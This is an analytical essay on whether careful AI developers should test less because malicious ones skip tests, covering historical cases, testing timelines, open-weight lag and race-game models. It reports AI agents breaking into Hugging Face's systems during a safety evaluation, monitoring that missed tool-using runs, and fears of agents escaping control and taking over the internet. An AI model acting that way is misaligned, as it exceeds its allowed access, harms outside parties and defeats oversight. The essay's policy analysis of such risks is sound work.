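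NotPetya, which appeared in June 2017, had no comparable restraint. The White House blamed the Russian military and called the malware a "reckless and indiscriminate" attack that was part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. The blogger Xanni (2018) quotes a WIRED article in which a former White House adviser confirmed an official estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) put the losses from their malware attacks at nearly $1 billion for just three victims.

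The security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios. If that share and the $10 billion total are right, the malware did roughly $2 billion of damage elsewhere, though the two figures come from different organisations and may not measure the same thing.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether NotPetya's developers tested how far it would spread. They may have misjudged the spread, or known and not minded. Either way, protecting bystanders can't have been a high priority. They may also have neglected their own side. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed to its own infected computers. If the American account is correct, the Russian military released malware that harmed Russians. So states probably won't keep every test that protects them, contrary to what the table assumes.

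NotPetya could spread only in the ways its developers had programmed. An AI agent that could find new ways into a network would be harder to predict, so a state would benefit more from testing it before release, and skipping those tests would put bystanders at greater risk.

### A cult that ignored its own results

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known example of a wealthy group that sought mass destruction. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, about the cult's chemical and biological programmes.

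Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to produce a biological toxin in 1990. The cult tested the product on mice, which showed no ill effects. A member also fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but the toxin did not make him ill. The cult still sprayed it from trucks near targets that included two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody appears to have been harmed.

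The cult kept the test of whether its weapon worked, as the table predicts, and then ignored the result. This may be partly because of how the cult was run, since a test is little use to an organisation whose members are afraid to report bad news. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary of the study by Danzig and colleagues, says that senior members often exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames the cult's engineering failures on unchecked fantasy and capricious leadership.

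Secrecy also made the cult's work harder. It avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchases, and Bleek thinks it most likely never had a dangerous biological agent. When police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected an imminent raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

The cult was careless with its own members' safety too. In March 1994 it tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but the sprayer on its van malfunctioned and contaminated the people operating it, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. There were other similar accidents, and Danzig and colleagues found that they did not deter the programme. The members may have been bad at protecting themselves rather than indifferent to dying, since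 Asahara had once taught that they alone would survive the apocalypse. The cult went on to kill 20 people in sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995.

Bleek warns against drawing general lessons from one very strange group. Some of Aum's difficulties would not apply to AI, because a group can test software hundreds of times without poisoning anyone. But a group that wanted a model's help with a biological weapon would still have to make and spread the weapon, and many of Aum's failures occurred at those stages. Asahara's followers were also not fully honest with him, and better software would not have changed that.

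### A more accurate premise

A malicious developer has reason to skip tests that protect other people, keep tests that protect itself or its plans, and hide the results. It would keep tests for dangerous capabilities. The Stuxnet case suggests that a state may also protect bystanders for legal or practical reasons, and the Aum case shows that a developer can keep a test and still learn nothing from it.

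A malicious developer may test more thoroughly than a reckless one in some areas. A criminal would first test whether a model can write malware, but a firm that sells a retrained model to businesses may never check, because it has no interest in malware.

This self-interest gives the public some protection, but only where the public and the developer want the same thing. A state that tests whether its model can escape reduces the danger to everyone. If it tests whether the model obeys, it reduces the risk of losing control of the model but also gets a more dependable weapon.

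## How much time does skipping tests save?

If a malicious developer still runs the tests it needs for its own purposes, it saves only the time the other tests would have taken. How that saving compares with a careful developer's lead depends on how long safety testing takes and whether other work has to wait for it.

### How long testing takes

AI companies rarely say how long they spend testing a model. The longest well-known figure is for GPT-4, which EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* says was evaluated for more than six months. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, about seven months before its launch in March 2023. But those seven months include the time spent finding the experts, and OpenAI did not say how long they had access to the model. OpenAI could also keep improving GPT-4 during that period, so the launch would not necessarily have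 come seven months earlier without the outside testing.

According to EA Crux Project, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers "just a few days" for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months. The newspaper's sources said testers had less than a week for one model, o3. According to OpenAI's documentation, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 15 days on o3 and a related model, while METR says it spent three weeks. All three figures could be right if different testers got access at different times.

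*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects many such statements by companies and outside testers. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access from four weeks before launch |
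| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days of testing |

These figures leave out the companies' own tests, which may take longer. Several testers can also work at once, so adding their times together would exaggerate the delay.

The figures also don't measure how long good testing would take. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop its experiments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that testers often share a single connection with a usage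 cap, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Going by the 2025 and 2026 durations in the table, a developer that skipped outside testing would save between a few days and three weeks per model. It would save more if careful companies tested as thoroughly as their testers want.

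### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

The wait before the release of GPT-6 Astra was longer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

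Testing was only part of what OpenAI did to prepare Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new benchmark of 20 recently disclosed security flaws, and assessments in which experts had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. The company also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and built monitoring that can stop it mid-task. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Some of this work may have started before 7 August.

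The 27 days are therefore a poor measure of how much time OpenAI would have saved by skipping tests. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but it did not say when it would otherwise have released the model. The tests after 7 August delayed the release by less than 27 days if Astra was still unfinished on that date, and the total delay was longer than 27 days if earlier security work had already held the model up.

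Many users also waited beyond 3 September. According to *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026), OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. It reserved the most advanced hacking capabilities for a separate programme for trusted users.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows roughly how far behind most malicious developers start. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score than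 the older model.

The lag in hacking is similar or somewhat longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

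Newer estimates of how far open-weight models lag range from three to nine months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) measured the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3. In November, Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cited Mozilla's estimate that the general gap had narrowed to just over four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The nine-month figure is a forecast for Chinese models that assumes new restrictions will work as intended.

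These estimates use different tests, and Raschka's describe individual models while Epoch AI's averages nearly five months of data. They may also be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

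Epoch AI and UK AISI also measure the lag between public releases, so testing has already shortened the lag they report. If a careful company spends three weeks testing a finished model, its measured lead over open-weight models is three weeks shorter than its lead in development. Four months is roughly the lead that remained after the leading companies had done their usual tests, so subtracting that testing time again would count it twice.

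### A worked example

Suppose a careful developer starts each round of development 120 days before a follower with equal resources. A round takes either developer 100 days of work, plus 20 days if it tests the finished model. The follower skips the tests, and its gain depends on how the careful developer organises testing.

If testing delays only the release, the careful developer can start its next round while testers examine its latest model. The follower then saves only one testing period in total. Its models come out 100 days after the careful developer's instead of 120, however many rounds they complete.

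The follower never overtakes the leader in this case, but the time it saves can still harm the public. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Skipping tests would shorten that time by a sixth.

If the careful developer waits for the results before starting its next round, it needs 120 days per round and the follower needs 100. The follower gains 20 days each round, so it catches up after 120/20 = 6 rounds. Both then release their sixth model on day 720, almost two years after the careful developer began.

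Testing can also run alongside development. If testers examine early versions and finish by the time the model is ready, testing delays neither the release nor the next round, and the lead stays at 120 days. OpenAI did some of this in 2024, when it gave outside testers unfinished versions of GPT-4o from early March. It launched the model on 13 May, and the testing continued until late June.

The table shows how many rounds an equal follower would need if testing delayed every round. I have rounded up to whole rounds.

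| Initial lead | 7 days saved per round | 20 days saved per round | 27 days saved per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| 120 days | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| 210 days | 30 | 11 | 8 |

How long this takes depends on the length of a round. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 about ten weeks apart. If each release counted as a full round, six rounds would take about 14 months. Shorter rounds therefore help the follower, if testing still takes as long and still delays development.

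Most of the other assumptions favour the follower. Few malicious developers have the chips and staff to match a leading company. One that kept half of the tests for its own benefit would save only 10 days per round and need 12 rounds. The example also assumes that testing teaches the careful developer nothing that speeds up its later work, and that the follower never suffers a serious failure.

It also leaves out theft and copying. Stolen methods help a follower whether or not anyone runs safety tests. If testing delays a release, it also delays any follower waiting to copy the model.

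Pressure to test earlier could make careful developers halt development for tests more often, which is the least favourable case for them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing just before release does nothing about models that thieves steal, employees misuse or companies lose control of during development. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before a company uses a model widely in-house. A company that halts development until it has the results protects more people than one that tests just before release, but it also loses more of its lead.

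Some safeguards slow development throughout rather than delaying it at one point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. In the example, if all development work were monitored and the company could not get more chips, a 100-day round would take 120 days, the same delay as waiting 20 days for test results. The real slowdown should be smaller, since OpenAI's estimate covers running models but not training them, which also takes a great deal of computing.

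### What skipping can cost

A developer that skips a test may have to repair the model later, when repairs are harder. If it built the next model on the same faulty code or data, it may have to redo that work too. A company or a criminal who sells hacking tools may also lose customers after a public failure.

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 show how long a failure can delay training. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments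 on 1 September.

OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had to isolate its training systems more strictly from the internet and moved much of its research to new environments one project at a time.

The two-week pause was over by 18 August, so if both stoppages began together, the large run was on hold for at least 24 days. If a failure delays a developer by 24 days and skipping tests saves 20 days per round, skipping saves time on average as long as fewer than five rounds in six end in such a failure. If skipping saved only a week, failures in about three rounds out of ten would cancel the benefit. A developer that cared only about speed might reasonably take that risk, particularly if it expected to hide its failures.

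However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety evaluation, so a developer that never ran the evaluation would have avoided this particular accident. OpenAI had not contained or monitored the agents well enough, and it later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. The case therefore shows the harm from weak safeguards during testing more directly than the harm from testing too little.

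Anthropic claimed that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, its earlier spending on safeguards saved it time. But Anthropic was commenting on a competitor's troubles, and Axios noted that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents.

Safeguards can drive customers away too. OpenAI warned that its protections for Astra might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to hacking. A reckless developer might win some of those customers by interrupting their work less often.

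Unlike OpenAI, a malicious developer might carry on after a failure, such as its agent attacking the wrong company. But OpenAI had the staff and money to rebuild its systems and resume work, while a small criminal group that drew police attention could lose everything.

### Do leads last, and do safety rules slow development?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Abiri challenges the political argument that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says the argument depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country more secure despite the risks of getting there. He writes mainly about the United States and China, but the first two assumptions also matter to the argument about malicious developers.

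Abiri argues that leads don't last, citing how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. He attributes this to falling costs, published research and models, and researchers who change employers.

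This evidence shows that a particular capability spreads quickly, but not that the leader loses its place, because the leader also improves. Scores on a test such as MMLU also converge once several models can answer most of the questions. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by about three months on average since January 2023, and its later estimate for 2026 was four months. Followers kept catching up with old models, but the gap to the newest ones stayed about the same or grew.

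A lead could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips had allegedly led Z.ai to postpone releases. It also reported that Western companies were making their models harder to copy, and estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if these measures worked. A lead that long would give careful developers more time for testing, so although this evidence counts against Abiri's first point, it does not support skipping tests.

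Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow development comes mostly from outside AI. Companies that tested new financial products under the supervision of a British regulator received approval 40 per cent faster than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced fees to fund reviews and later reformed the process. Abiri argues that fixed deadlines and clear requirements let companies plan ahead.

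These examples show that a better-funded or better-designed review can be faster than a bad one, but not that it is faster than no review. Even 9.9 months is more than twice the four-month lead that Epoch AI measured. The financial regulator also chose which companies to admit, so some of the difference may come from the companies themselves.

Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. A small AI company could face the same problem if it had to produce as much paperwork as a large one.

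The best evidence for the other side is one of his own examples from AI. To show that Chinese companies do not work without rules, he cites a report that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared a similar process within weeks, once regulators had standardised the documents. But if a six-month review held up every round of development, a careful developer with a 120-day lead would lose all of it in the first round. With a delay of one week per round, an equally fast follower that skipped the review would need 18 rounds to catch up.

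## Should careful developers test less because others will not test?

Testing less would give careful developers a better chance of finishing first but a higher chance of an accident. This trade-off might seem worthwhile if reviews slow careful developers and miss malicious ones. Researchers have studied it with mathematical models of races, and in 2026 two of these researchers ran a simple race with human players.

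### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that takes more precautions is therefore less likely to win, but less likely to cause a disaster if it does.

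Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, m. The larger m is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. If m is 1, the least capable team can match the most capable one by dropping every precaution while the other takes them all. If m is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the range of capability.

Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team with no enmity values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

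Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues find that these two effects cancel out when every team chooses a safety level of s = m/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, every team chooses full safety. In either case, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

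In this model, the race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the formula gives s = 1/2, so each team takes half the possible precautions and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, each takes a fifth of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the two original teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety.

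The race is more dangerous when teams know more about each other. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| Maximum capability, m | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When everyone knows both teams' capabilities, the stronger team always wins, but it cuts its precautions if its rival is close behind. At an enmity of 1, the stronger team's level of safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. These incentives are a drawback of having companies publish what their models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

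No team in this model wants a disaster. They all take risks only in order to win, so they are reckless at worst.

### Adding a malicious team

The calculation below adds a malicious team to the case in which nobody knows any team's capability. The paper by Armstrong and colleagues does not include this calculation.

Two teams compete, and their capabilities are random, as before. The malicious team takes no precautions, so its score equals its capability, and its victory counts as a disaster. The careful team chooses its level of precaution, s, and wins only if its capability exceeds the other team's by more than s.

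We can draw all the possible pairs of capabilities as a square with sides of length m. The pairs that let the careful team win form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length m − s. The triangle takes up (m − s)²/(2m²) of the square, provided that m is at least s. The careful team's victory is safe with probability s, so its chance of winning safely is:

s(m − s)²/(2m²)

This is highest when s = m/3, or at full safety if m is 3 or more.

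| Maximum capability, m | Best s against a like-minded team | Best s against a malicious team | Chance of winning safely with that choice | Chance of winning safely with full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 7.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 28.1% | 28.1% |

This gives some support to the strong conclusion. When m is less than 3, the careful team should take fewer precautions against a malicious rival than against a like-minded one. Against a malicious rival, cutting safety helps only where risk-taking matters a lot relative to skill.

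The benefit is small in the middle of the table. When m is 2, dropping a third of its precautions raises the careful team's chance of winning safely by 2.3 percentage points, but leaves it with a 7.4 per cent chance of winning and causing a disaster itself. When m is 1, cutting precautions is clearly right, since a team that takes every precaution can't win at all. But even the best choice fails about 93 times in 100.

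A head start helps much more. Suppose m is 1 and the careful team gets one extra point of capability, exactly the amount that full safety takes away. Its best s rises to about 0.82, and its chance of winning safely rises from 7 per cent to 54 per cent. Even with full safety, that chance would be 50 per cent. In such a race, keeping malicious developers behind would do far more good than cutting tests.

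The careful team may also know how far ahead it is. If its lead is more than 1, the most that full precautions can reduce it by, the team can take every precaution and still win. If it is behind, it can't win even by dropping them all. It therefore gains from cutting safety only when its lead is between 0 and 1, and then it should cut only as much as it needs to win.

The previous section estimated that careful companies lead the best open-weight models by about four months and that outside testing takes at most about three weeks. Most malicious developers depend on those open-weight models, so a careful company usually has time for the tests. The case for testing less is stronger when the malicious developer is a state with its own frontier model, or when testing delays every round of development and gradually uses up the lead.

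The results also depend on how bad a malicious victory would be. If it were half as bad as an accidental disaster, the careful team would choose full safety when m is 2. If it were 1.5 times as bad, the best s would fall to 1/3. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than an accident could therefore recommend fewer precautions than someone with the opposite fear, even if both accept the same model.

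The calculation also assumes a single winner and independent teams. But a criminal can still use a hacking tool after a careful company has built a better one, and malicious developers often get their capabilities from careful ones.

### When unsafe developers move faster

*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models many rounds instead of a single contest. Developers meet in pairs and need a certain number of steps to win a large prize. Safe developers pay an extra cost and take one step per round, while unsafe ones move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out all their earnings. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to copy those who earn more.

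When the prize is close and far larger than the earnings from each round, the outcome depends on two thresholds. Unsafe developers are v times as fast as safe ones, so prizes arrive v times as fast if everyone is unsafe, but each developer then suffers a setback with probability p. Developers are therefore better off on average if everyone is safe, as long as p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads by itself only when the risk of a setback is high. Han and colleagues find that this risk, p, must be greater than 1 − 1/(3v), where v is how many times as fast unsafe developers move. If they move 1.5 times as fast, all the developers would be better off safe above a risk of about 33 per cent, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only above about 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, the population drifts towards unsafe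 development.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful only between the thresholds, and that below 33 per cent it could do harm by slowing progress. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. An extension spreads the damage from a setback among the competitors and gives the same results, but members of the public who aren't in the race may still suffer without sharing the prize. A society that counted their losses would want developers to take precautions even when the risk of a setback was lower.

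The model also includes inspectors who sometimes catch unsafe developers and take away their earnings for that round. The chance of getting caught doesn't appear in either threshold, presumably because one round's earnings are tiny compared with the prize. Small fines would do little to deter a malicious developer in a short race.

Some of the simulated developers start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This strategy can reward a safe rival and punish an unsafe one. But if the rival is a malicious developer that is unsafe in every round, the punishment doesn't change its behaviour, and the developer copying it ends up taking the same risks.

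### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on 338 people recruited online. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

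The participant who had gone further won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied participants split the prize. No round paid more than 2.4 units. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For someone who chose Unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Someone who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

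Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. Participants in the 90 per cent version didn't choose Unsafe significantly less often than those in the 60 per cent version, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict participants' choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

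Participants' clearest tendency was to copy their rivals. When a participant had just chosen Safe and the race was level, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. For example, a participant with an otherwise 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe would have a chance of about 65 per cent. This result was statistically strong in the two most complete versions of the analysis (p = 0.002 and p = 0.001).

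The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so someone with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe would drop to about 43 per cent. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers left out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

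Fernández Domingos and Han say their findings are exploratory and don't prove that one move caused the next. In the experiment, a setback also harmed only the participant who had taken the risk, so we can't tell whether people would endanger others to win a race, as a company does if it releases a dangerous model early.

People with no reason to wish anyone harm often became less careful after seeing a rival take risks. A company that believes malicious developers skip tests may skip them too, even if the belief is wrong or those developers are too far behind to be a threat.

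### Company promises that depend on rivals

Some companies take competitors' behaviour into account in their safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said in the new version that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

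The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. This makes sense for misuse, but not for accidents. If one company's model might escape human control, a second company that relaxes its precautions adds another chance of escape. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitors should prevent two companies from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other, but it sets no minimum, so a very careless competitor could still lead OpenAI to lower its standards far.

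The clause applies only to a release that OpenAI can see, so it would cover a company that openly publishes a dangerous model with weak safeguards, but not a malicious developer that works in secret.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the result for teams that know each other's capabilities, in which the leader takes fewer precautions when its rival is close.

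Anthropic's nearest competitor is usually another company that also tests its models. If Anthropic paused to test and OpenAI overtook it, Anthropic would lose customers, but no malicious developer would have taken the lead. The danger from malicious developers can justify testing less only if the competitor who benefits from a pause is malicious or is likely to supply a malicious developer.

### Amodei's two essays

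In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did so because AI had begun to speed up AI development (*recursive self-improvement*) and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

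Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models available then. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but not to stop training models.

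In the first essay, Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets outsiders check what the company does but doesn't slow it down. Slowing down depended on coordination with other companies, and then with other governments.

Anthropic went further two months later, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sarcastic article about the plan, reports that the start moved from November to January and that no accident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

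According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead if Chinese companies kept working at the same speed and gained nothing from American models.

When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. This would give people time to study a model before developers use it to build its successor, but the delay would be longer than most of the testing delays in the previous section.

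*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) addresses the idea of racing against malicious developers almost directly. Amodei has long said that Anthropic should start a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible. In the new essay, he explains that a company does this by showing that careful practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to adopt them. He says it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. As evidence, he says that when recruits turn down a company and cite a responsible practice at Anthropic as the reason, that company soon becomes more interested in the practice.

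This mechanism can work on a reckless company that needs staff and customers. It would have much less effect on a criminal group, whose customers may prefer a model without safeguards. Amodei also accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while its own safety standards remain "woefully inadequate".

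Anthropic's competitors did not all slow down with it. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce the limits. Le Pogam also objected that rules for frontier companies would favour those that can afford large legal teams. His objections are to a legal speed limit and don't show that Anthropic should have tested less.

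### The dispute about China

The main political objection to slowing down is that China would not slow down too. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on 13 September, the day after the first essay appeared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States leads China and will continue to do so, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leavy took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (UnHerd, 2026).

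80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts.

Amodei accepts much of this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued in September that American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese companies remain free to advance. He wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. He thinks both countries would have more room to negotiate if these measures widened the American lead over three to five years. Anthropic made a similar case in May, arguing that democracies have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

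Sacks assumes that China would keep the same pace if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones. Chinese companies learn from American models and research, and use methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back each model for another six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it.

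On this estimate, longer testing before release might not reduce the American lead at all. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. Each improvement in capability requires several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind less than one might expect. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

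Nobody has tested these predictions, and the 13-to-14-month figure describes a situation that has never occurred. If America slowed down, Chinese companies might do more research of their own. But Sacks's conclusion needs evidence too, because the present gap doesn't show how China would react to a change in American policy.

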